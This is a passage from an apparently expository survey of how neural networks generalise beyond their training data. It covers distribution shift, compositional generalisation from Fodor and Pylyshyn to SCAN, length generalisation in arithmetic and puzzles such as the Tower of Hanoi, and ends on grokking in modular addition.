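If inductive biases differ so much, one might expect two models with the same ordinary accuracy to have very different accuracy on shifted data. For a time the evidence suggested otherwise. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models on original test sets and on shifted versions of them, including new photographs for familiar benchmarks, satellite images from later years and wildlife pictures from new camera locations. The two accuracies usually rose together, in a relation close to

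Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = α · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + β

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = −0.5, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy would score about 78% on the shifted data, and one with 95% would score about 87%. Models with different architectures, training times and amounts of training data mostly fell on the same line. The practical lesson was that anyone who wanted a better score on shifted data should improve ordinary accuracy.

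Miller and colleagues also found that the relation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data was much weaker for some kinds of artificial image noise, and for tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. A line fitted to measured shifts also can't show how a network will perform on unmeasured ones, unless success on one unfamiliar test predicts success on another.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested language models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from one of two datasets and tested them on seven others. The largest OPT model, trained on the dataset SNLI, scored 96.1% on new SNLI examples and 86.0% on a similar collection called MNLI. It scored only 49.7%, about what guessing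 would give, on PAWS, where paired sentences share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing. Smaller OPT models did worse on MNLI but no worse on PAWS, so accuracy on new SNLI examples predicted accuracy on MNLI but not on PAWS. The largest OLMo2 model did better than OPT on PAWS, scoring 69.6%, but worse on a set of science questions, where it scored 60.7% and OPT scored 76.8%.

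Better models tend to do better on everything, which could make any two tests look related. Boglioni and colleagues therefore saved each model at several points during training and predicted its score on each unfamiliar test from its ordinary accuracy at that point. They then correlated the residuals (actual score minus predicted score) for each pair of tests to see whether scores on the two improve together for some reason besides ordinary accuracy. They found no consistent pattern. A pair of tests could have a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and larger models were no more consistent.

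The two findings are compatible. Miller and colleagues compared many models on one shift and showed how much of the difference in performance ordinary accuracy explains. Boglioni and colleagues followed individual models across several shifts and studied the variation that ordinary accuracy doesn't explain. The second study covers one task and models with at most 32 billion weights, so it provides little evidence about the strongest current systems. But it does show that a good score on one unfamiliar test doesn't establish a general ability to handle unfamiliar cases.

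### Training for features that stay reliable

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to change what a network learns directly. It needs training data from several environments, such as different hospitals or cameras. A shortcut often works better in one environment than in another, whereas the features that make an answer right should work equally well in all of them. The method therefore looks for features Φ such that a single classifier w, applied to those features, is the best possible one in every environment at once. In practice it minimises

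Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖gradient of Rₑ with respect to w‖² ]

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If w is already the best classifier for an environment, changing it slightly doesn't reduce the loss there, so the gradient is zero. A large gradient means that this environment would be better served by a different classifier.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" describes a test in which a network had to sort coloured handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels were randomly made wrong, so the digit's shape could predict the label only 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. A network trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and scored about 17% on the test. One trained with invariant risk minimisation scored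 about 67%, because the difference between 80% and 90% showed that colour's link to the label was unstable.

Later results for invariant risk minimization were much less favourable. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) proved that in a simple linear setting the method can fail unless there are more training environments than dimensions of misleading features. It also showed that with non-linear networks the method can fail badly when the test data differ enough from the training data, which is the situation it was meant for. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), by two of the method's four inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, compared it and several rival methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets. No method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

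One difficulty is that the environments have to differ in the relevant features. If the top-left pixel is red in every photo from every camera, its relation to the label is stable, so the penalty doesn't discourage the network from using it. Someone has to know, or guess, which features might change and collect data in which they do.

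## Combining familiar parts in new ways

Most sentences are new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who learns that "to dax" means a certain kind of hop can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice and then walk", because they already know what the other words mean and how to combine them. Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. A network could instead learn every combination as a separate item and still fit the training examples, so here too, whether it generalises depends on its inductive bias.

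### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) makes the best-known argument that neural networks lack the right structure for combining familiar parts in new ways. It argues against connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple connected units at the level of thoughts as well as brain cells.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument starts from the observation that any native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A tourist with a phrase book could know one and not the other. They called this property systematicity and held that thought has it as well as language. They were willing to bet that most animals have it too, so that an animal able to learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle could also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

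They argued that symbol systems explain systematicity. If the thought that John loves the girl consists of separate symbols for John, loving and the girl, arranged by a rule, then a mind that can form it also has everything it needs to form the thought that the girl loves John. The networks they considered had no such parts. One unit might stand for "John loves the girl" and another for "the girl loves John", and a network could contain either without the other. A network could also infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q".

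An engineer could add the missing units by hand, but Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this would not explain why nature produces only systematic minds. They argued that the only known mechanism for ensuring systematicity was a symbol system. A network can run a symbol system, as a computer's circuits do, but then the symbols explain the systematicity and the network is merely the hardware. Connectionists therefore had to choose between implementing symbols and leaving systematicity unexplained.

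Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objected that the argument would also rule out systematicity in networks that run symbol systems, which everyone agrees can be systematic. He traced the mistake to the assumption that each concept has its own fixed unit or group of units. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activity across many units that also help to represent other concepts, and the pattern can vary with the concept's role. "John" can then have one pattern as the lover and another as the beloved, so the two sentences have different representations.

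Chalmers also trained a network to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into 13 numbers and to recover the words from them. Five possible words in each position gave 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. A second network then learned to turn the 13 numbers for an active sentence directly into those for its passive version. After training on 75 pairs, it got all 50 of the others right. This is a weaker test of new combinations than it sounds, because the first network had already trained on all 250 sentences. But the result did counter Fodor and Brian McLaughlin's narrower claim, made in 1990, that such operations need explicit symbols for the parts of the sentence.

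Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that showing a network can be systematic doesn't explain why minds must be, since a slightly different network would not be. Chalmers replied that a slightly differently wired brain might not be systematic either. He argued that what matters is whether a system that develops under normal conditions reliably ends up systematic, but conceded that connectionists had no account of development that would show this. A year later, *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) listed several networks proposed as answers to the challenge and found it generally unclear whether they answered it.

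### Copying even numbers

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, trained a network to copy ten-digit binary numbers. The network had ten input units, ten hidden units (the layer between input and output) and ten output units. It learned the task easily when trained on all 1,024 numbers. Marcus then trained it only on the 512 even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and tested it on odd ones. Given 1111111111, it output 1111111110. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of layers or the order of the examples didn't help. When Marcus informally showed adults a five-digit version, they consistently copied the final 1.

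The failure follows from the formula that adjusts the weights. For the weight from hidden unit a to output unit j, each training step makes the change

Δw = η · (tⱼ − oⱼ) · oⱼ(1 − oⱼ) · hₐ

where η is the step size, tⱼ is the target for the output unit, oⱼ is its actual output and hₐ is the hidden unit's activity. Both oⱼ and hₐ lie between 0 and 1. For the last output unit the target is 0 in every training example, so tⱼ − oⱼ is always negative and every step lowers the weights leading into it. The formula has no term for the other nine outputs, so success in copying those digits doesn't change these weights. The outputs do influence one another indirectly, through the hidden layer, but the weights from there to each output still depend on that output's own targets.

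The input side has a matching problem, because the weights leaving an input unit change in proportion to that unit's activity. The last input is 0 throughout training, so its weights keep their random starting values. When an odd number switches this input on for the first time, its signal passes through these untrained weights towards an output unit that has learned to give 0.

Marcus trained a network to copy all the numbers, even and odd, and then taught it to reverse the digits using even numbers only. It still failed to reverse odd numbers, despite its earlier practice with the last digit.

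Marcus accepted that the network's answer was reasonable given its data. "Copy every digit" and "copy nine digits and write 0" fit the even numbers equally well, just as two rules fitted the cat photos with a red pixel. People choose to copy every digit, probably because they see two matching rows. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) points out that a network's inputs and outputs are separate spaces, with no single obvious way to match one to the other. Shuffling the output columns in the same way for every example would make the task no harder for the network, but a person would no longer see it as copying.

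Humans prefer such general patterns from early in life. *Relations between Variables*, a later book chapter by Marcus, describes seven-month-old infants who listened for two minutes to made-up sentences that all followed one pattern, such as "ga na ga". The infants then heard sentences made of new syllables, and paid attention for longer when the pattern was different.

Modest changes to the network remove the failure on odd numbers. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, repeated the task with five-digit numbers and simple linear networks. The ordinary version had a mean squared error of 0.99 on odd numbers, while four altered versions all had errors below 0.0001. One alteration encoded the digit 0 as the number 1 and the digit 1 as the number 0, so the last input was active throughout training and its weight could learn. This works only because a single digit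 stayed constant. With two constant digits, the training data wouldn't determine which input belongs with which output. Another version forced the weights to preserve the size of the input, so the last digit couldn't vanish.

The other two versions are more useful. One applied the same small set of weights at every position, as convolutional networks do, so whatever it learned about copying the first digit also applied to the last. The other converted each binary number into a single ordinary number, so the network only had to learn y = x, and this also worked for larger numbers. The drawback of this second approach, as *Relations between Variables* notes, is that a network with one input unit, one output unit and one weight extends a rule such as y = 2x to every number but can't learn arbitrary pairs, such as people and their telephone numbers.

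The failure on odd numbers is therefore specific to networks that learn separate weights for each digit. Transformers use the same weights at every position, so the result doesn't directly apply to them. However, in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus still treats the local way networks learn as an inherent obstacle.

### Learning a new verb

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested more modern networks on something closer to language. Their SCAN dataset contains 20,910 commands built from 13 words, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left twice to face backwards, jump, and then walk three times, which is written as LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time.

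After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. One network still scored about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands, but its score fell to 54% with 2% and 5% with 1%.

Lake and Baroni then trained the networks on "jump" by itself and on all the commands that didn't contain it, such as "run twice", and tested them on commands that combined "jump" with other words, such as "jump twice". The best of the 180 designs got 1.2% right. When "turn left" took the place of "jump", the best design got 90.3% right, because the action LTURN also occurred in the answers to many other training commands, such as "walk left", so the networks saw how it combines with other actions. JUMP had occurred only in the answer to "jump".

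The networks' internal codes for the commands support the same conclusion. In one network, the code for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", with similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 means the codes point in the same direction. The nearest neighbour of "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. The network hadn't grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so what it had learned about "run twice" didn't extend to "jump twice".

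A network could reach 90% accuracy without having learned the rule. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". All 45 commands it got wrong combined another command with "turn left" or "turn left thrice", each of which it could carry out on its own.

A small translation test gave a similar result. Lake and Baroni added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", with a French translation, to a network's training data. The network then correctly translated only one of eight simple variations, "he is daxy". It translated all eight correctly with "tired", which it had seen in 80 different constructions.

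*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) used new divisions of the SCAN data to confirm the weakness of recurrent networks. Other designs did better. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reported that well-tuned networks with attention generalise to some degree. In *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019), Dessì and Baroni found that convolutional networks did far better than recurrent ones on the hardest tests, but they concluded that their network hadn't learned systematic rules.

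### How many combinations a learner needs

Suppose a language has 10 verbs and 10 modifiers, which make 100 combinations. Ten combinations are enough for every word to appear once, but then a learner can't tell which part of the result comes from the verb and which from the modifier. If the right answer is always the verb's contribution plus the modifier's, 19 combinations are enough to work out the rest, such as "run" with all ten modifiers and "slowly" with the other nine verbs. The answer for "jump twice" is then the answer for "jump slowly" plus the answer for "run twice" minus the answer for "run slowly".

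With 100 verbs and 100 modifiers, 199 of the 10,000 combinations are enough, so the share needed falls from 19% to 2%. This assumes that the learner already combines the contributions of verb and modifier by adding them. A learner that treated each combination as a separate item would need all 10,000.

The experiments don't point to a single share either, because so much depends on which combinations are missing.

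| Training data | Share of all cases seen | Correct on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, random sentence pairs | 60% | 100% |
| SCAN, random commands | 80% | 99.8% |
| SCAN, random commands | 4% | About 93% |
| SCAN, random commands | 1% | About 5% |
| SCAN, "jump" only by itself | 63% | 1.2% |
| SCAN, "jump" by itself and in 32 longer commands | 63% | 88.4% |

In the 10-by-10 language, holding out "jump" would mean training on 90 of the 100 combinations and failing on the other ten. Adding a few of the held-out combinations to the training data makes a large difference. SCAN has 7,706 longer commands that contain "jump". Training on 8 of them as well raised the score on the others to 38.3%, 16 raised it to 77.8%, and 32, or about 0.4% of them, raised it to 88.4%. Lake and Baroni say a person would need none, though they didn't test people on this.

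The high score with 4% of the commands is also less surprising than it looks. Nearly all SCAN commands join two shorter phrases with "and" or "after", and there are only 102 such phrases, about as many as there are combinations in the 10-by-10 language. Even when the training data held just 2% of the commands, every phrase in the test had already appeared in training, about eight times on average, so the network only had to join familiar phrases.

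*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) separates the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its variety in image models. Adding more data wasn't enough, and accuracy on unseen combinations dropped by 27% to 95%. Using more classes helped, even with the same number of images, as did including more of the possible combinations. So a larger dataset improves compositional generalisation if it adds new combinations, but more examples of the old ones may do little.

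### Practising on many small languages

In their SCAN paper, Lake and Baroni suggested that a network might learn general rules of combination if it practised on many tasks with similar rules. They tested this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) by training a standard transformer with a method they called meta-learning for compositionality. Each training task used a small made-up language. The network received a few instructions with their meanings and then had to interpret new instructions in the same language. For example, if "dax" means a red dot, "zup" means a yellow dot and "dax fep" means three red dots, the natural answer for "zup fep" is three yellow dots. The same words have different meanings in the next task.

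Memorising the meaning of "dax" is useless in this training, because the word's meaning changes from task to task. To do well, the network has to infer the meanings of words from the examples it has just received and then combine them. In the SCAN experiments, by contrast, every word had a fixed meaning, so a network could do well in training by storing how each familiar verb behaves.

New York University (2023), where Lake worked, reported that the network did as well as people on this kind of task, and in some cases better. The network and people both outperformed ChatGPT and GPT-4, though results from 2023 language models are weak evidence about current ones. Since the network's architecture was ordinary, the ability must have come from the training. That counts against the view that such networks can't behave systematically at all. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) has since extended the training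 method to abstract spatial reasoning, so the method isn't specific to language.

Critics doubt that this answers the 1988 argument. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that some network could have compositional abilities. A training method that reliably produced such abilities would contradict their main criticism, but the paper gives several examples in which the 2023 network fails. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) examined the version with the best scores, which had a reputation for being "perfectly systematic". It could interpret one string of words correctly but fail on a slightly modified string in the same made-up language. Small changes to the mix of training tasks could also produce plainly unsystematic networks.

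That dependence on the training mix is a bigger problem than the individual errors, since people make errors too. Children grow up with very different languages and experiences, yet Fodor and Pylyshyn claim that they all learn to understand both sentences about John and the girl. If a small change in training can remove a network's systematicity, the method doesn't yet meet Chalmers's condition that normal development should reliably produce it. But a network trained on only one kind of task is weak evidence about whether broader training could meet that condition.

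## Carrying a learned procedure to longer and harder cases

Someone who can add three-digit numbers on paper can also add thirty-digit ones, because the procedure is the same for every column. Length generalisation is the ability to apply a procedure learned on short cases to longer ones. Neural networks often lack it, even on tasks they perform perfectly at the lengths they trained on. Sometimes the network never learned the general procedure. In other cases it can't do enough computation before answering, or it has learned the procedure but makes an error somewhere in a long series of steps.

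### Adding longer numbers

To work out 358 + 467, a person starts on the right and carries a 1 whenever a column adds up to ten or more. A transformer reads the whole sum at once and normally writes the answer from the left. As *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) explains, it has to identify every position in the text that affects the digit it is about to write. These include the two digits in the same column and any digits further right that could produce a carry. The first digit is the hardest because it can depend on the last column. For example, 55555 + 44444 is 99999, but 55555 + 44445 is 100000.

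A transformer needs information about each digit's position to find the right column. Absolute position encoding supplies it by adding a different list of numbers to the token at each position. A model trained this way on five-digit numbers has not been trained on a digit in sixth place. According to *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), such a model has to learn the rules of addition separately for every position. Absolute positions therefore cause a version of the failure seen in Marcus's digit-copying network, even though transformers apply the same weights at every position, which should protect them from it.

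The same paper trained transformers on numbers of up to five digits and tested them on numbers of six to twenty. Every model was perfect up to five digits. With absolute position encoding, the best models got 3.1% of six-digit sums right and none of the longer ones. Relative position encoding, which represents the distance between tokens, raised accuracy on twenty-digit sums to 21.3%.

Researchers then found several ways to make the general procedure easier to learn. One is to write all the numbers backwards, so the model produces the units first and each new digit depends only on one column and the carry from the previous one. Index hints put a letter in front of each digit to mark its column, as in a3b5c8 + a4b6c7, so the model can match letters instead of counting places. Randomised positions label the tokens with increasing random numbers, such as 3, 17 and 42, so the model has already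 seen large position numbers in training when it is given a longer sum. A scratchpad gives the model space to write out its working. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) and *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) summarise the results.

| Method | Longest numbers in training | Result on longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 5 digits | 3.1% correct at 6 digits, 0% beyond |
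| Relative positions | 5 digits | Generalised to 15 digits, 21.3% correct at 20 digits |
| Reversed digits, no position encoding | 10 digits | Generalised to 11 digits |
| Scratchpad and random spacing | 10 digits | Generalised to 12 digits |
| Reversed digits, index hints and two position methods combined | 40 digits | Generalised to 100 digits |

The last result was fragile. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) trained the same kind of model ten times on sums of up to 40 digits. The training loss fell almost to zero every time, but the ten models differed widely in accuracy on longer sums, and a researcher could not have used the training results to pick the best one.

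More data of the same length may not help much. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that model size and the number of examples often don't determine length generalisation. Size did matter in the five-digit experiments, where the widest models with relative positions reached 75% accuracy on 17-digit numbers. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), the number of examples determines how reliably they identify the right function, while the length of the longest examples determines how far beyond them the model can extrapolate. A few long examples can therefore help more than many short ones. This fits experiments on multiplication, in which one method worked on longer numbers only after researchers added a few long examples to the training set.

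### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Suppose a model reads a list of swaps applied to five cups in a row and has to give their final order. A person would follow the swaps one at a time. A transformer can use fewer steps in sequence by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. Ten rounds of this are enough for 1,024 swaps, and twenty are enough for about a million. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers is fixed, so for any network that uses this method, a long enough list will need more rounds than its layers can perform.

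Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe this limit using complexity theory. A transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows polynomially with input length, where a gate can test whether most of its inputs are on. Theorists widely believe, but haven't proved, that the cup problem lies outside TC⁰ (*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, 2024).

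The limit changes if the model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so later computation can build on it. A model with 12 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can pass information through up to 12,000 layers in sequence. In the cup problem, it can write down the new order after every swap, which makes each step easy.

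How much this adds depends on the number of steps. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model can still solve only problems that a computer with a logarithmic amount of memory could solve. If it grows in proportion to the input's length, the model can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, which is enough for the cups. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes in its summary of this work that with a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The fixed-depth limit on answering at once therefore doesn't apply to a model that can write as much as it needs.

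The steps in a model's chain of thought don't have to mean anything to a reader. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a New York University experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. A sensible-looking chain is therefore weak evidence that the model followed it to reach its answer.

The depth limit can't explain the failures on six-digit sums, because a circuit of fixed depth can work out all the carries in a sum at once. *ALTA* (2024) gives more direct evidence that the problem lies in training. It converts a program for addition directly into a transformer's weights, without training. The network runs the same layer N + 2 times for numbers of N digits, and it got every sum right in a test with numbers of 1 to 50 digits. The parts of the program needed for three-digit numbers are enough for numbers of any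 length. So a transformer can represent the general procedure, but ordinary training usually finds a different solution, even when the training sums use every part of that procedure.

### How errors build up over many steps

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, it completes T steps without an error with probability p^T. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9%, it is about 90%. Over 10,000 steps, 99.99% accuracy per step gives about 37%.

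Both assumptions behind this calculation can fail, so it doesn't prove that language models can't do long tasks, although some researchers have treated it as proof. Suppose the model makes an error on 1% of steps but checks its work and repairs nine errors out of ten. The rate of uncorrected errors is then 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. A separate checker can help even more. For example, AI systems have written long mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can verify. But checking does little if the model makes the same mistake each time it looks at a step.

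### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known evidence that reasoning models fail on longer problems is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which used four puzzles of adjustable size to test models that write a long chain of thought. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs has 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length. In Checker Jumping, two groups of pieces swap sides along a row. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left together. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

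The team collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer for the main models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves. Marcus points out in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that it scored under 80% with seven discs (127 moves) and almost always failed with eight (255 moves). Other models' accuracy also collapsed at some size in every puzzle.

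If errors on each move were independent, accuracy would decline more gradually. At the same error rate per move, a model that solved 80% of seven-disc puzzles would solve 64% with eight discs, and one that solved 60% would solve 36%. The models also wrote less as they approached the point of collapse, despite having plenty of tokens left, and putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve, although the method is the same. In River Crossing, it failed with three pairs, which take only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing solutions may be rarer on the web, in which case familiarity mattered more than length.

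Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests did not distinguish between being unable to solve the puzzles and being unwilling to write out every move. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But at about ten tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit only becomes a problem at 12 or 13 discs, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed before nine. Stopping early could explain the sudden drop and the shorter answers, but a wrong move before the fiftieth is harder to explain that way.

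Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disc puzzle, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Their success shows that they could state the method, but not that they could carry it out for thousands of moves. It is also weak evidence of reasoning, because many copies of this program are on the web.

His objection to River Crossing is stronger. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but the Apple team counted these cases as failures. The Decoder reports that when Spanish researchers repeated the test using only solvable puzzles, models reliably solved even large ones but had trouble with some of moderate difficulty. So size is a poor measure of how hard a River Crossing puzzle is for a model.

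Marcus concedes that many people also fail with eight discs, but replies that computers exist to do long, tedious tasks reliably. Reliability is a fair standard for a useful tool, but it doesn't show whether a model has learned the procedure, because a person can understand the Tower of Hanoi and still lose track after 200 moves.

Later models have the same kind of difficulty. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell abruptly as the puzzles grew, often by more than 50%. They argue that the accuracy of a model following a real algorithm should decline gradually, so an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. But accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi would also fall steeply for a model that followed the right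 algorithm with rare random slips, because the number of moves roughly doubles with each disc.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of success at 99.9% per move | Chance of success at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 14 | 16,383 | Almost 0% | 19% |

Where the errors occur is more informative than how steeply accuracy drops. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the solution method and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh request containing only the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. Voting works well on errors like these, since several independent attempts will rarely agree on a wrong move. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used this approach to solve the puzzle with 20 discs,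 a little over a million moves, without a mistake.

In Checker Jumping, models made almost no errors on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting can't fix those, because most of the votes are for the wrong move. Pushkin and Abbé had the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its attempts disagreed, so that a bad move might cause a visible contradiction. They then combined plans that started from neighbouring positions. With this method o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, which take 195 moves, while the one-move method failed beyond 11 pieces. GPT-5.2 solved 80% with 17 pieces, or 323 moves. Different models also had trouble with largely different moves, so the puzzle alone doesn't seem to make those moves difficult.

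These successes depended on software that divided the task into small pieces, and Pushkin and Abbé also supplied the method. The results show that a system built around a language model can avoid the collapse, but not that the model would have organised the work this way by itself.

### Whether chain of thought is a mirage

A chain of thought can extend a procedure to longer cases only if the model writes the right steps for problems longer than those it trained on. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that models mostly reproduce the patterns of steps in their training data. To control that data completely, they trained models from scratch on puzzles with strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and another moves the first letter to the end. Applying them in that order turns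 APPL into NCCY and then CCYN.

Models trained only on four-letter strings solved every four-letter puzzle but none with two, three, five or six letters. Given IGLLQ, for which the right answer is TYYDV, one model answered TYYV, leaving out a letter and producing a string of the length it was trained on. Accuracy on new combinations of the operations was 0.01%.

Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that a model with about 600,000 weights is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. The revised study covers models from 62,000 to 3 billion weights. It also includes two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, which the team trained further on puzzles with two operations. Both then scored 100% on puzzles with two operations but 0% on puzzles with one. On puzzles with three operations, they scored 0% and 0.26%. These results weaken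 the objection, though all of these models are still small compared with leading systems.

The training data are a bigger problem for the conclusion. If every example has four letters, "process every letter" and "write four letters" fit the data equally well, as "copy every digit" and "write 0 at the end" did in Marcus's experiment. Zhao and colleagues found that performance on other lengths improved when they gave the model text of varying lengths. The two larger models still learned the narrower rule, even though they had been trained on a great deal of ordinary text. But the result doesn't show what a model learns from examples of many lengths.

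Their mathematical argument has the same weakness as the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. It shows that the test loss is at most the training loss plus 2BΔ and a small sampling term, where B is the largest possible loss and Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test contains only lengths that never occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss.

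Goedecke also argues that the letter puzzles involve computation, not reasoning, because solving them never requires choosing between approaches or backtracking. The study therefore provides little evidence about models that try an idea, notice a problem and start again. He adds that the study does not compare models with people, who also reason badly outside their own fields. That is true of difficult subjects, but it is a weak defence here because a person who can shift four letters can presumably shift five.

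Other experiments have found that chains of thought do help on unfamiliar cases. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), small transformers trained to write intermediate steps got 92% of out-of-distribution cases right on a sorting task, against 18% for models that answered directly. On another task in the paper, both kinds of model failed. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the successes: a problem can be new as a whole even though every step in its solution is familiar. In that case, the error from limited data grows in proportion to √(T/n), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of training examples of each kind of step. A chain 100 times as long therefore needs about 100 times as many examples to keep this error the same.

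The argument works only if the individual steps resemble those in training. Adding two digits and a carry is the same step in the twentieth column as in the second, but a model with absolute positions may be unable to locate the twentieth column. Some architectures can avoid this problem by using external memory. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gave a memory tool to state-space models, which otherwise compress everything they read into a fixed amount of memory. With the tool, the models learned to solve logic problems on small graphs and extended the method to graphs with 1,000 nodes. They generalised less well on the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the answer.

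## How to tell a learned rule from a collection of shortcuts

Correct answers on unfamiliar cases suggest that a model has learned the underlying rule, but a large enough collection of shortcuts can cover the same cases. A test score alone is therefore not enough to establish whether a model has learned a dataset's generative structure, which is the set of rules or the causal process that produced the data.

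Suppose a walker moves along a row of five squares, starting at the left end. A model reads the moves so far (left, right or stay) and predicts which moves are possible next. The state is the square the walker is on, and the rules are that each move changes it by at most one and that the walker can't leave the row. A model has learned this structure if it meets three conditions:

- Its internal numbers track the walker's square.
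- It uses those numbers to produce its answers, so changing them to the values for the last square makes it stop predicting "right".
- It keeps working when the process changes, for example when someone tells it that a wall now separates two of the squares.

Good prediction doesn't guarantee any of these. A model could do well on short lists of moves by memorising them. If researchers can work out the square from a model's internal numbers, the model contains that information but may not use it. A model that does use it may still fail when the wall is added.

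Researchers usually check for the state by fitting a linear probe, a weighted sum of the internal numbers that predicts the state as closely as possible. They often report the fit as R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction no better than always guessing the average.

### A network that adds by turning a circle

A clear example of a network learning a rule is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

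The network soon got every training pair right but still did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

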